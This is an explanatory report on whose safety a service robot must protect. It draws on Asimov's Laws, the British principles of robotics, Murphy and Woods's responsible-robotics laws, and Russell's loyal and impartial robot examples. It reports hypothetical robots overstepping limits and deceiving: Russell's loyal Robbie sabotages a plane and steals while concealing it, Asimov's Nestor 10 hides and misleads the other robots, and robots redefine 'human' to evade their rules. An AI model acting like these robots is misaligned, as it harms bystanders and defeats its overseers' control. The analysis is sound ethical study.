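# Whom a service robot must protect: owners, bystanders and strangers in danger

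## The question: who is protected, and from what

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside factory production, at home, in business or in public places. It might vacuum a flat, carry plates in a restaurant or deliver medicines in a hospital. Each robot belongs to someone, but it works among people who neither own nor command it. Novelists, philosophers, engineers and lawmakers have proposed rules to keep people safe around robots. These rules differ in whom they cover and in whether they only forbid a robot to hurt people or also require it to help them.

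Suppose a household robot is carrying its owner's shopping home. Just ahead, a woman looking at her phone is about to step in front of a tram. The robot did not cause the danger, the woman is a stranger to its owner, and its only instruction is to bring the groceries back. It could shout, catch her by the arm, or keep going.

Scheutz and Arnold (2016) describe a very similar case in *Feats without Heroes*. A companion robot is out shopping with its user, whom it has to get home safely, when someone falls onto the subway track two minutes before a train arrives. The person is too frail to move, and the other passengers can only shout. So the robot leaves its user on the platform, climbs onto the track, gets the person back up to the platform and braces to be pushed along the rail by the braking train.

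### Scope and content

People who disagree about the tram may disagree about the rule's scope, meaning the set of people it covers. A rule might cover only the owner, cover everyone equally, or cover everyone but give the owner's interests extra weight. People may also disagree about the rule's content. A no-harm rule forbids the robot to injure anyone in its scope. A rescue rule requires the robot to act when someone in its scope is in danger that the robot did not cause.

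Scope and content are easy to confuse. An owner who says "it's my robot, it doesn't have to save strangers" may think that strangers don't count, or that a robot owes rescue to nobody, including its owner. The table shows how the robot would behave at the tram stop under each combination of scope and content, and what would happen if the owner were there too.

| Whom the rule covers | No-harm rule | Rescue rule |
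|---|---|---|
| Owner only | The robot carries on. Nothing in the rule stops it from knocking the woman over if she is in its way. | The robot carries on. It would put the shopping down only if its owner were the one stepping off the kerb. |
| Everyone equally | The robot carries on, taking care not to bump her into the road. | The robot drops the shopping and tries to stop her. If its owner were in the same danger, it would go to whichever of them it had the better chance of saving. |
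| Everyone, with extra weight for the owner | The robot carries on, taking care not to bump her. If it could not avoid hitting either her or its owner, it would hit her. | The robot drops the shopping and tries to stop her. If its owner were in the same danger, it would go to the owner first, unless the woman's chances were much better. |

A no-harm rule only forbids the robot from harming the people it covers. Extending the rule from the owner to all of humanity would protect the woman from the robot, but it would not require the robot to stop her from stepping in front of the tram. That would require a rescue rule that covers her.

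If a rescue rule covers everyone, giving the owner modest extra weight doesn't change the original case, because the owner stands to lose only a bag of groceries. It matters only when the owner has something serious to lose. The weight could be as small as a tie-breaker or so large that even the groceries outweigh the rescue, in which case the robot behaves as if the rule covered only the owner. A designer can also give the injury and rescue rules different scopes. Forbidding the robot to injure anyone while requiring it to rescue only its owner is coherent, and some buyers would probably want that.

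Rescue rules are harder to write than no-harm rules. In the notation that Scheutz and Arnold propose for robots, a norm obliges or permits an action or a state of affairs in a given context. A no-harm rule is naturally about actions, such as not striking people. A rescue rule is more naturally about a state of affairs, here that the woman is out of the tram's path. The robot could bring that about by shouting, waving at the driver or grabbing her coat, so whoever writes the rule has to decide which of these means the robot may use and what it may sacrifice in doing so.

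A no-harm rule requires much less, and a robot can often obey it by stopping. The SeeLight S1, a two-armed household robot from the Chinese company GigaAI, has sensors that should freeze its movements the instant it touches a child or a pet, according to Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*. The robot would freeze whether the child was the owner's or a neighbour's, but freezing would not help anyone at the tram stop.

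The two kinds of rule can also conflict, because a rescue may injure the person being rescued. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, describe a boy who chases his ball into traffic. A passer-by pushes him clear, and the boy breaks his arm. Under the law of intentional torts, which deals with deliberate acts that wrong another person, the passer-by is not liable. This is because of presumed consent, which applies when the rescuer knows that the boy has not agreed but reasonably believes he would have if there had been time to ask. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that a robot could rely on the same presumption when it pushes someone out of the path of a car. But they also question whether a robot should ever presume consent, since doing so erodes people's authority over their own bodies. A no-harm rule without exceptions would forbid the push, so a designer who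 wants both rules has to specify which one takes priority and how bad an injury is acceptable.

### Owner, operator, user, bystander

In the tram example, the same person bought the robot, gave it its orders and will eat the groceries. These are often different people, so this report uses a separate term for each. The owner is the person or organisation the robot belongs to. The operator is the person or organisation that runs or commands it. The user is the person it is serving at the time. A bystander is anyone near the robot who is none of these, like the woman at the kerb.

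The engineers' own vocabulary has fewer terms for the people around a robot. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a service robot by the useful tasks it performs in personal or professional use, and an operator as the person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot. A later draft (ISO, 2025) adds changing the robot's program to the operator's duties. Its general terms also include a task programmer, but not an owner, user or bystander.

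A robot's owner, operator, user and bystanders can all be different parties. Suppose a hospital buys a robot and sends it home with a patient to fetch things, remind her about her pills and report to the ward. The hospital is the owner, the patient is the user, and a neighbour who drops in is a bystander. The operator may be a nurse at a screen or a contractor. Other arrangements are just as likely. *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015), published on Robohub by the Open Roboethics initiative, a thinktank, describes a case where the buyer might be the patient, the hospital or a worried relative.

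A rule that protects only the owner may not protect the patient. If the hospital owns the robot, the rule, taken literally, protects nobody in the flat, because a hospital has no body to injure. If her son bought it, the rule protects him, though he may live in another city. People who favour an owner-only rule presumably mean to protect the user or the household, but the usual argument for it is based on purchase. In an earlier poll by the initiative, on self-driving cars, some respondents said, "I bought the car. It should protect me." That argument doesn't apply to a patient who borrowed the robot.

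Ownership sways people's judgments about care robots. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll with 325 responses about two imaginary patients who order a care robot to bring them something unhealthy. Emma, 68, is an alcoholic and wants a drink against her doctor's advice. Jack, 42, is severely obese, has had a stroke and wants junk food. More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should comply at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. When asked directly whether ownership should make a difference, respondents split evenly. The respondents chose to take part in the online poll, which concerned obedience and involved no third person in danger. Still, it suggests that ownership influences many people's judgments in particular cases, though only about half think it should.

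The hospital robot is also hard to classify under the standards. ISO does not count a robot as a service robot if its maker intends it as medical electrical equipment, so a machine that fetches items and gives reminders qualifies, but one that monitors a patient's heart may not. IEEE's *Service robots*, from the engineers' professional association, classifies a robot that delivers medication in a hospital as a professional service robot, and the same platform as a personal one when it assists in a home. This change of class does not affect how much danger the robot poses to the neighbour who brings soup.

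Companies are already separating the roles of owner, user and operator in ordinary homes. The SeeLight S1's maker plans to send 100 robots to households on free trial, according to People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial*, so those families will use a robot they did not buy. Frandino's *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Reuters, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that offers cleaning by humanoid robots as a service. Paying for that service does not make the customer the robot's owner. The operator can also be a stranger. R&D World's *UniX AI’s new robot can tackle your household chores* notes that buyers of NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, have to share remote access to their private rooms because the robot is not fully autonomous.

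Bystanders have the least say. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), a study of robot tutors that criticize a learner within earshot of others, uses the word much as this report does, for people who are present but not directly taking part. The danger in that study is embarrassment. Many bystanders don't know they are near a robot. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) studied a robot placed on a city street, and for much of the time most passers-by walked past without noticing it. People who haven't noticed a robot cannot have accepted its risks and cannot ask it for help.

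### What the robot is able to do

The shopping robot has a choice only if it is physically able to reach the woman before the tram does. If it is too slow and too far behind, it fails no one, because no rule can sensibly require what it cannot do. A faster robot in the same spot could reach her in time. If it carried on with the groceries, that would result from a decision, either its own or the one its designers made when they settled what it would respond to. Each improvement in speed, strength or eyesight lets a robot reach more strangers, so rules have to cover some cases that used to be plain bad luck.

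Scheutz and Arnold make a similar point about the subway. Everyone on the crowded platform is equally close to the person on the track, but only the robot can do anything useful, so people might judge it for staying put. Scheutz and Arnold recall the Confucian philosopher Mencius's example of a child at the edge of a well, and ask what decent person would not stop to keep the child from falling in. But when a human jumps in front of a train to save someone, philosophers call the act supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires, partly because of what the rescuer stands to lose. A robot has no fear or pain, and no children who depend on it. Scheutz and Arnold therefore wonder whether a robot can ever go beyond its duty, or whether an act that would be heroic in a person is simply the best available action for a machine.

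However, a robot's rescue attempt can still burden other people. If the robot is crushed, its owner loses it, and the user on the platform may need help getting home. Someone who thinks owners should not have to pay for the rescue of strangers will resist the claim that a robot must attempt a rescue because it can. Scheutz and Arnold say that wider policy debate will have to settle the order of priorities.

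*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) offers some evidence of what the public expects. It recounts earlier experiments with a runaway rail car that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Participants blamed a robot less than a human repairman for diverting the car, but more for leaving it alone. In follow-up work that varied the robot's looks, participants blamed mechanical-looking robots more for holding back than for acting, but blamed humanoid robots, AI systems without a body and humans more for acting. The tram is an easier case because stopping the woman kills nobody, so these results may well understate how much people would expect of a robot there.

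### Rules for robots and rules for makers

So far the rules have looked like instructions that the robot itself follows. Many such rules exist, at least on paper. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids robots from injuring human beings or letting them come to harm through inaction. In *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a language model checks a fictional robot's possible actions against a numbered list of principles and marks the actions that break them.

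Other rules bind the people and companies that make, sell, own or operate the robot. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) argue in *Principles of robotics* that only these rules make sense. The fourteen signatories, from engineering, law, philosophy and the arts, object that Asimov's laws address robots as if they were people. They add that no robot could know all the ways a human being might come to harm, and that the humans who design and use a tool are responsible for it. Their five principles therefore address designers, sellers and users. For example, robots should be safe products, and it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars. An owner may also have to supervise a user, as when a parent buys a robot for a child.

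An earlier wording of the principles would have favoured owners at strangers' expense. It gave manufacturers and owners the right to build "self-defence" into a robot, which might have meant electric shocks for thieves and vandals. Boden and colleagues deleted that right, so the no-harm rule covers even a person who is attacking the robot. None of the five principles requires anyone to build a robot that rescues people.

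That gap may have a practical cause. A maker can satisfy much of a no-harm rule before the robot leaves the factory, with padding, weak motors and a cap on speed. These protect owners and strangers alike, without the robot having to recognise either. Makers can't build in rescue the same way, because someone or something has to notice the woman at the kerb, anticipate the tram's movement and act within a second or two. A law that required makers to provide for rescue would therefore also require some rule inside the robot, or a human operator watching at the right moment.

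Whether the rule applies to robots or to their makers also affects who is responsible if the robot carries on without helping the stranger. If it applies to robots, the robot broke it, but if it applies to makers, an investigator would look for the people who decided what the robot should do when it sees a stranger in danger, or who never considered the matter.

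## Asimov's First Law and the people it leaves out

The best-known rule for protecting people from robots comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov, an American science fiction writer, first set out his Three Laws of Robotics together in the short story "Runaround" (1942), and nearly all the robots in his later stories obey them. Under the First Law, a robot must never injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one get hurt. Under the Second, robots must obey human beings unless an order conflicts with the First. Under the Third, they must protect themselves unless that conflicts with the other two.

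The First Law contains a no-harm rule and, in its inaction clause, a rescue rule. Both cover everyone, since "a human being" could be anybody and none of the three laws mentions an owner. At the tram stop, a robot that followed the laws would have to drop its owner's shopping and go after the woman. If the owner shouted at it to come back, it would have to ignore him, because obedience ranks below saving her.

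Asimov's characters don't always read the First Law as protecting everyone equally. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes one story in which a robot may not harm a human of either "variety skunk or variety angel". In another, a robot tells someone that it must guard his safety ahead of anyone else's, although nothing in the law's wording supports this preference.

Asimov wrote in his autobiography that he included the inaction clause because of "The Latest Decalogue", Arthur Hugh Clough's Victorian satire on the Ten Commandments. It contains the lines "Thou shalt not kill, but needst not strive / officiously to keep alive." Clough was mocking people who think they have done their duty if they haven't killed anyone. Under Asimov's clause, robots don't have that excuse. He credited the laws as a whole to his editor, John W. Campbell, who suggested them in a conversation in December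 1940. In a second-hand account of that conversation on the book site 1000Kitap, Campbell's first rule is only that robots can't harm people. If that is accurate, Asimov added the inaction clause himself.

### Deleting the rescue rule

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), which Asimov (1950) reprinted in *I, Robot*, the rescue rule causes so much trouble that the robots' makers remove it. Physicists at Hyper Base, a research station, sometimes have to step into a field of gamma radiation. A person can safely stay there for half an hour, but gamma rays destroy a robot's brain. Whenever someone steps in, the nearest robot rushes in to drag him out. The robot succeeds if the field is very weak, which stops the work, but in a slightly stronger field it collapses on the way and the base loses an expensive machine.

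The staff tried arguing with the robots, who replied that a man might forget the time and stay for an hour. Strictly ordering the robots to keep out failed too, because obedience and self-preservation rank below human safety. So the government got the manufacturer, U.S. Robots, to build a few robots with a shorter First Law: "No robot may harm a human being." These robots still could not attack the physicists, but they could leave them alone in the radiation.

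The physicists are easy to sympathise with, because they knew about the radiation, had taken precautions, and had suffered only two accidents, neither fatal. But the original clause sets no threshold for how likely or serious a harm must be before a robot has to step in, and it makes no exception for risks people choose to take.

Taken literally, the clause would require a robot to work without rest, since somebody somewhere is always in danger. The philosopher James Moor pictured a robot roaming the world trying to prevent harm. *Asimov's First Law*, a post on the blog Preposterous Universe, complains that the laws were never workable, especially the First. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published the same year as "Little Lost Robot", takes the idea to its extreme. His robots guard people so thoroughly against danger, stress and unhealthy habits that there is nothing left for anyone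 to do.

Still, the makers cut more of the First Law than they needed to. An exception for small risks that people had knowingly accepted would have kept the robots out of the gamma fields while requiring them to go in after a physicist who had fainted there.

Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, is horrified when she learns of the change. Her colleague Peter Bogert, a mathematician, challenges her to name one way in which a robot with the shorter law could hurt anyone. She asks him to imagine one holding a heavy weight above a man. Her argument has three steps:

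1. The robot knows that it is strong and quick enough to snatch the weight away before it lands. Letting go therefore doesn't count as harming the man, and the law permits it.
2. Once the weight has left the robot's hands, only gravity is acting on it. The robot is no longer doing anything to the man.
3. The robot can now change its mind and let the weight fall. That is inaction, which the shorter law allows.

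The man is crushed, and at no point has the robot broken its law.

The two halves of the First Law depend on each other. Dropping a weight above someone is harmless only if the robot then catches it, and only the inaction clause requires it to. Without that clause, the robot can justify a dangerous act by citing a later rescue that it has no duty to perform.

Bogert calls this "an awful stretch of imagination", and Calvin's version does need a robot with a grudge. But a robot without one could cause the same harm after a change of plan. Suppose a robot is pushing a stranger's wheelchair across a busy road when its owner orders it home. Leaving the kerb was safe because the robot was going to reach the other side. Under the shorter First Law, it would have to obey the order and leave the stranger in the traffic, since the cars would cause any injury.

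Speed and strength make the loophole bigger. A slow robot would know it couldn't catch the weight, so even the shorter law would forbid it to let go. The better a robot's reflexes, the wider the range of dangerous actions it can start while expecting to prevent the harm.

A maker could close the loophole without restoring the whole rescue rule by requiring a robot to deal only with dangers it created, such as a falling weight or a wheelchair in the middle of the road. The robots at Hyper Base could then ignore the gamma rays, which they hadn't switched on, but the shopping robot could also ignore the woman at the tram stop. Calvin's argument proves that a no-harm rule needs some duty to act, but not that robots must save strangers from dangers the robots had no part in creating.

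The rest of the story also exposes a weakness in the full First Law. An exasperated physicist tells one of the altered robots, Nestor 10, to go lose itself, and it hides among 62 normal robots that look identical to it. To find it, Calvin seats a man under a falling weight, which a force beam knocks aside at the last moment, and watches how the robots react. In all ten trials, all 63 robots spring forward to save him, though Nestor 10 is only pretending that it has to.

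Next she tells them that deadly electric cables lie between them and the man. She expects the normal robots to try anyway, but none of them moves. Nestor 10 has persuaded them overnight that a robot destroyed on the way would save nobody and would lose the chance to save someone else later. The normal robots still have their rescue rule and believe the man is in danger, but they sit still because they have accepted another robot's estimate of their chances. A person who relies on a robot's rescue rule is also relying on its judgment about when a rescue is hopeless.

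Calvin catches Nestor 10 by sitting under the weight herself and warning the robots that lethal gamma rays will cross the room, but using harmless infrared. Only Nestor 10 has learned at the base to tell the two apart, so it alone gets up. It then turns on her, and the staff destroy it with real gamma rays. Calvin thinks the remains of its First Law still restrained it. The general in charge agrees to destroy the other altered robots and to make do with normal ones or none.

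Roger MacBride Allen took a kinder view of the shorter law in his authorised sequels, which began in 1993. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* describes their "New Law" robots, which also lack the inaction clause. In the novels, the robots' designer wants them to be humanity's partners rather than its slaves, and a robot that must stop what it is doing to help whenever a person is at risk has little freedom.

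### Who counts as human

Even the shorter law protects everyone from direct attack by a robot. But changing the meaning of "human being" can strip some people of all protection without changing the law's wording.

In Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), a party of travellers visits the planet Solaria, where a robot overseer attacks one of them, a man called D.G. According to Fandom's *Robots and Empire*, a fan-written summary, the travellers can't understand how the First Law allowed it. Daneel, a robot in their party, works out that the overseer recognises people as human only if they speak with a Solarian accent, as D.G.'s companion Gladia does. D.G. sees that this is dangerous for Solarians too, since one who had lost her voice, for instance, might not count as human.

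The overseer hasn't broken the First Law as it understands it. It doesn't regard D.G. as a human being, so it has no duty to spare or rescue him. A visitor who asked beforehand whether Solarian robots followed the First Law could honestly have been told that they did.

Solarian robots are built with a definition of "human", but in *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn* (1958) a robot's owner provides one during the story. The people of Sirius have bred themselves to be uniformly tall and to look alike. One of them orders his robot to kill Bigman Jones, a much shorter man, and persuades it that Bigman isn't human, and the robot nearly kills him.

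A robot that takes its owner's word on who is human ought to worry bystanders more than Solaria does, because the owner doesn't have to change the robot's design. The Second Law ranks below the First so that nobody can order a robot to hurt a human being, but the owner of such a robot can get around that ranking by telling it that someone isn't human.

Robots can also redefine who counts as human. In an interview that Ingersoll (1987) edited as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov*, Asimov recalls that an editor once wanted the ultimate robot story from him, and that he decided the only way to write it was to get around the Three Laws. In the resulting story, "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", two robots consider whose orders deserve obedience. They settle on people who are fit by mind, character and knowledge, regardless of bodily form. They then judge themselves the fittest of all and conclude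 that they are the human beings whom the laws protect.

Clarke points out that a maker could define "human" by skin colour, height or accent. According to a line he quotes from *Robots and Empire*, the laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be". The robots in that novel foresee enormous destruction if different robots use different narrow definitions of "human", so they adopt the widest one they can find, which includes every member of the species *Homo sapiens*.

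A robot on a pavement can't verify that someone is human. It has to rely on what its sensors detect and what it already believes. In Asimov's *The Naked Sun*, the detective Elijah Baley points out that a robot can unknowingly break the laws, for instance by adding something to a person's food that it doesn't know is poison. He therefore restates the First Law so that it covers only harm the robot knows about. He also imagines a robot warship that assumes all other ships are unmanned, and so could kill their crews without knowingly harming anyone.

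Real robots have had trouble identifying people too. Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University observed in 2009 that many robots detected people indirectly, by heat and motion, which worked only in restricted settings. Such a robot could miss someone lying unconscious in the snow, who gives off little heat and doesn't move but urgently needs rescue. Sensors have improved since then, but whom a rule protects still depends on how "human" is defined, including in the plain-language rules that developers now write for robots. In practice, the engineer who chooses the sensors can end up setting that definition.

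### Rules for the people behind the robot

Murphy and Woods's more basic objection to the First Law is that it makes the robot responsible for everyone's safety. Legally, a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. After an accident, people will look for whoever set the robot up wrongly, gave it bad instructions or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods add that responsible people can expect others to ask for an explanation and to impose consequences if it isn't good enough, but a robot can't take part in that process.

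"Beyond Asimov: The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics" proposes three replacement laws. Under the first, nobody may deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it, as a system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. In practice, robots would carry recorders like an aircraft's black box and have a safe response ready if they lose their radio signal. The third law lets a robot protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly.

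The second law that Robin Murphy and David Woods propose in "Beyond Asimov: The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics" matters most to bystanders, because it requires a robot to respond to people as their roles demand. Murphy and Woods ask whether a robot in a hospital corridor should merely avoid hitting people or should also say "excuse me", and whether a passer-by could use a robot's communication equipment to report a fire. The robot would then be useful in an emergency, but the passer-by would still have to notice the fire.

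Asimov might not have minded this correction. In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he wrote that a robot should "meet certain safety standards as any other machine should". He also argued that the Three Laws apply to every tool, and his First Law for tools is that they must be safe to use. That version omits the rescue rule, presumably because people don't expect tools to rescue anyone.

Boden and colleagues had similar reasons for addressing their British principles to people rather than robots. They drafted the principles in 2010 at a meeting of two public research councils, for engineering and the arts. They think their proposed register might be needed only where ownership isn't obvious, as with a robot that roams outside a house or works in a hospital. The register would give an injured person a starting point for finding out who was responsible, even if the designer and a user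 who had modified the robot turned out to share the blame. Under the principles, nobody should design robots mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.

Suppose a delivery robot knocks a man down. If his only protection is a First Law inside the robot, that protection depends largely on whether the robot recognised him as human. If it didn't, it broke no rule by its own classification, and in any case he can't sue it. Under the British principles, he can find out who is responsible for the robot and claim compensation, whether or not it recognised him as human. The risk of such claims also gives makers a reason to prevent the accident.

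The woman at the tram stop has less protection. The robot didn't put her in danger, so she has nobody to claim against, and the British principles contain no rescue rule. Murphy and Woods's "highest professional standards" could cover rescue, but only if the profession chose to include it. Of the rules in this section, only Asimov's original First Law would have required the robot to help her.

The two approaches are compatible. Alan Winfield, one of the British signatories, later built a laboratory version of the First Law, and a government could in principle hold makers responsible for installing something like it. Whoever drafted that requirement would have to define "human being" and decide how much danger calls for a rescue. On Solaria, D.G. learned the definition only when the overseer attacked him. If the legal requirement were published, strangers could at least read the definition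 and object to it before they met the robot.

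## Russell's robot that serves only its owner

Asimov's Three Laws don't mention an owner, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, begins with one. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that a robot should have no goal except to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. If only one person existed, it would be clear whom the robot should serve, but with many people, someone has to decide whose preferences count and by how much.

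Russell uses the example of an owner called Harriet and her robot, Robbie. He rejects both a loyal robot, which counts only its owner's interests, and an impartial robot, which gives every person's interests the same weight.

### Harriet's loyal robot

Harriet has scheduled a meeting with the secretary-general for half past seven on the evening of her twentieth anniversary dinner. Robbie tells her not to worry, because it has delayed the secretary-general's plane by causing a computer malfunction.

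If Harriet cared about other people, Robbie would never try this, because it aims to satisfy her preferences and she would be appalled. If she doesn't care, nothing stops it from delaying planes or stealing from strangers' bank accounts to fill hers. If she were sadistic, Robbie would look for ways to hurt people for her enjoyment. Rohin Shah, who summarised the book in his Alignment Newsletter while a graduate student at Russell's research centre, points out that loyal robots would do the most for people who care least about others, because those robots would have more plans to choose from.

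One possible remedy is strict liability, under which Harriet or the manufacturer would have to pay for any damage Robbie did, much as dog owners in most US states have to pay if their dog bites a child. This would give Robbie a reason to keep Harriet out of trouble. But Russell points out that Robbie can do that by making its actions undetectable, so he expects it to go on delaying planes and stealing money.

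Even a Robbie that never broke the law would be unpleasant to live near. It would cut into the supermarket queue whenever it could. If a passer-by had a heart attack while Robbie was carrying the groceries home, it would walk on so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. Lawmakers could close each loophole as it appeared, but Russell thinks they would end up passing hundreds of laws a day. People mostly don't exploit such loopholes, either because they understand the moral principle behind the law or because they aren't ingenious enough to find them. A loyal robot could be ingenious enough to find them and have no moral principles to stop it from using them.

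Russell lists the queue and the heart attack together, but they are different kinds of failure. Robbie makes other people in the queue worse off, while the man with the heart attack would be in the same danger if Robbie had stayed at home. A rule against harming anyone might prevent the harm in the queue, but only a rule requiring rescue would help the man.

### The robot that leaves for Somalia

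Russell takes the case for an impartial robot seriously. He thinks designers should judge a machine's choices by their expected consequences, and the simplest way to do that for many people is to add up the benefits, counting everyone equally. The economist John Harsanyi proved, from fairly weak assumptions, that an agent acting for a group must maximise some weighted sum of its members' utilities, which measure how well things go by each person's own preferences. He also argued that an agent with no personal stake should weight everyone equally.

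Russell imagines an impartial robot, Robbie, whose owner Harriet comes home after a long day without time for lunch and asks for dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, tells her to cook for herself and leaves. Harriet may be proud of Robbie, but she has spent a lot of money on a robot that has left her. Russell concludes that nobody would buy such a robot, so companies wouldn't build it and people in Somalia wouldn't benefit. Carmakers may face a similar problem, since many buyers want a car that puts its passengers first.

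That conclusion is probably right for households, though a charity or a fire service might want a robot that helps whoever would gain the most. *How to make AI that works, for us*, a BBC Science Focus article setting out Russell's argument, mentions another weakness they would have to guard against, which is that people would have a reason to exaggerate their needs.

Russell suggests giving Robbie some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for the robot. If society wants Robbie to help other people as well, it may have to compensate her. Robots could also coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia at once, in which case Robbie might not have to go. Russell doesn't work out any of these possibilities.

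Linking a robot's loyalty to its price has awkward results. The most expensive robots would be the least likely to stop and help a stranger. A robot on loan from a hospital would owe its patient no more than it owed her neighbours, because she paid nothing for it.

### Why one weight isn't enough

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of the book on his blog Overcoming Bias, that giving Harriet any extra weight "could induce Robbie to steal, or cut lines, on her behalf". Partial loyalty would then bring back the cheating that made Russell reject full loyalty.

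An illustration with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that Robbie picks whichever action gives the highest value of

*w* × (benefit to Harriet) + (benefit to everyone else).

If *w* is 1, Robbie is impartial. The larger *w* gets, the closer it comes to being loyal.

Finishing an errand is worth 1 to Harriet. On the way, Robbie passes a stranger who would like help getting a pram up some steps, which is worth 3 to him. Robbie stays on the errand only if *w* is above 3. At the supermarket, jumping the queue would be worth 2 to Harriet and would harm the other shoppers by 5 in total. Robbie jumps the queue if 2*w* is above 5, which means *w* is above 2.5. Any weight large enough to keep Robbie on the errand therefore also makes it jump the queue.

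A designer can separate the two decisions by making Robbie give double weight to the harms it causes. The harm from jumping the queue then counts as 10 instead of 5, but the calculation for the errand doesn't change, because declining to carry a pram doesn't make the stranger worse off than he already was.

| Robbie's choice | *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 | *w* = 4 | *w* = 4, harms count twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
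| Finish the errand or help with the pram | Helps (1 against 3) | Helps (2 against 3) | Finishes the errand (4 against 3) | Finishes the errand (4 against 3) |
| Jump the queue or wait | Waits (2 against 5) | Waits (4 against 5) | Jumps (8 against 5) | Waits (8 against 10) |

Doubling is enough for this queue, but not always. If the other shoppers lost only 3, Robbie would compare 8 with 6 and jump, although they would still lose more than Harriet gained. To prevent this in every case, the multiplier on harms must be at least *w*. If the two are equal, Robbie favours Harriet when deciding whom to help but gives her gains and strangers' losses equal weight when deciding whether to hurt anyone. Even then, it would steal from a rich man if the money would do Harriet more good than it did him, so it would still need some flat prohibitions.

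A weight of 4 makes Robbie stop for the heart attack. If survival is worth 1,000 to the passer-by, it far outweighs the ice cream, even after weighting. But people in Somalia may be in just as much danger, so the same weight won't keep Robbie at home to cook dinner. A weight above 1,000 would, but then Robbie would also ignore the passer-by. Coordination between robots is more promising, because others may already be helping in Somalia while Robbie is the only one near the passer-by.

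The conflict gets worse as robots get faster. If Robbie could help five strangers with their prams in the time one errand takes, only a weight above 15 would keep it on the errand. Without a separate penalty for harm, a robot with that weight would impose a loss of 30 on other shoppers to gain Harriet 2.

Compensating Harriet solves the errand problem, however heavily Robbie weights her interests. If the stranger or a public fund pays her 1 for the interrupted errand, she loses nothing and everyone else is still 2 better off, so Robbie helps. Somebody would have to set the price in advance, because there is no time to negotiate during a heart attack.

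### Is causing harm worse than failing to help?

Giving extra weight to harms assumes that hurting someone is worse than failing to help him. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, may reply that a loss of 5 is equally bad whoever causes it. Russell is a consequentialist, but he accepts that a machine with limited computing power may get better results by following moral rules than by calculating every case from scratch. A rule against harming strangers is a good candidate, because people can leave their money in a bank or wait their turn in a shop much more easily if they don't have to worry about other people's robots.

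Russell comes close to such a rule when he deals with sadistic owners. He quotes Harsanyi's view that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anyone to help him hurt another. But Russell uses this view only to justify ignoring malicious preferences, and Harriet has no malice towards the other shoppers and just wants to get home.

In the comments under Hanson's review, one person argues that a penalty for harming others amounts to a large bonus for helping them. Another replies that a robot can treat losses and gains differently if it measures both from the status quo. The second commenter is right about the arithmetic, as the last column of the table shows. But the robot then has to identify the status quo, which can be hard.

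Suppose again that a robot abandons a stranger's wheelchair in the middle of a busy road. The robot has only stopped helping if we measure from that moment, but it has put someone in danger if we measure from before it took hold of the wheelchair. Designers should use the earlier starting point, or the robot could escape the penalty in the way Susan Calvin described with her falling weight. To count harms, a robot also has to know a good deal about what people are entitled to. For example, a robot that joins the back of a queue delays everyone who arrives later, but nobody calls that a harm because people already agree on whose turn it is.

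An extra penalty for causing harm can also prevent a rescue. Suppose that Robbie can reach someone in trouble only by shoving through a crowd, which would do 4 units of harm to the people in it and spare the person 7. Robbie goes if it counts the harm it causes once, but stays where it is if it counts that harm twice, because 8 is more than 7. When a life is at stake, the benefit usually exceeds the harm by much more, so doubling would rarely stop a robot from saving someone's life. An absolute ban on causing harm would prevent any rescue that meant bruising a bystander.

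### Other people's robots

Hanson's second reply is that Russell seems to imagine that only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, the others would watch for cheating and coordinate to discourage it. Hanson expects no more trouble from clever robot servants than from clever human ones. Shah makes a similar point but is less sure of the outcome. He thinks it depends on whether AI makes it easier to break social norms or to detect and punish people who break them.

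Russell and Hanson disagree about how likely a robot is to be caught jumping a queue. Suppose that Robbie is completely loyal and that Harriet must pay the other shoppers their 5 if anyone catches Robbie. Jumping gains her 2, so it is worth the risk if the chance of getting caught is below 40%. Russell expects Robbie to lower that chance, while Hanson expects the neighbours' robots to raise it. Neither gives evidence about which effect would be stronger. A court could also impose a fine of 50, and then jumping would not be worth the risk even if the chance of getting caught were only 5%.

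The comparison with human servants makes loyal robots seem better than they are. Human servants have consciences, and most would stop to help someone who collapsed in front of them, even if the ice cream melted. Policing works only if there is a violation to report, so unless some law or custom required Robbie to help the man with the heart attack, the other robots would have nothing to punish. If they were loyal too, they would also walk past. Hanson's reply may deal with the cheating, but it doesn't address the problem of strangers in danger.

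### What an owner is entitled to

Russell and Hanson both assume that buying a robot gives Harriet some special claim on it. The Open Roboethics initiative tested a related intuition in its care-robot poll. It asked about Emma, the alcoholic patient, "should the care robot fetch the drink for her?" and then "What if Emma owns the care robot?" Respondents were much more willing to let a patient have her way if she owned the robot.

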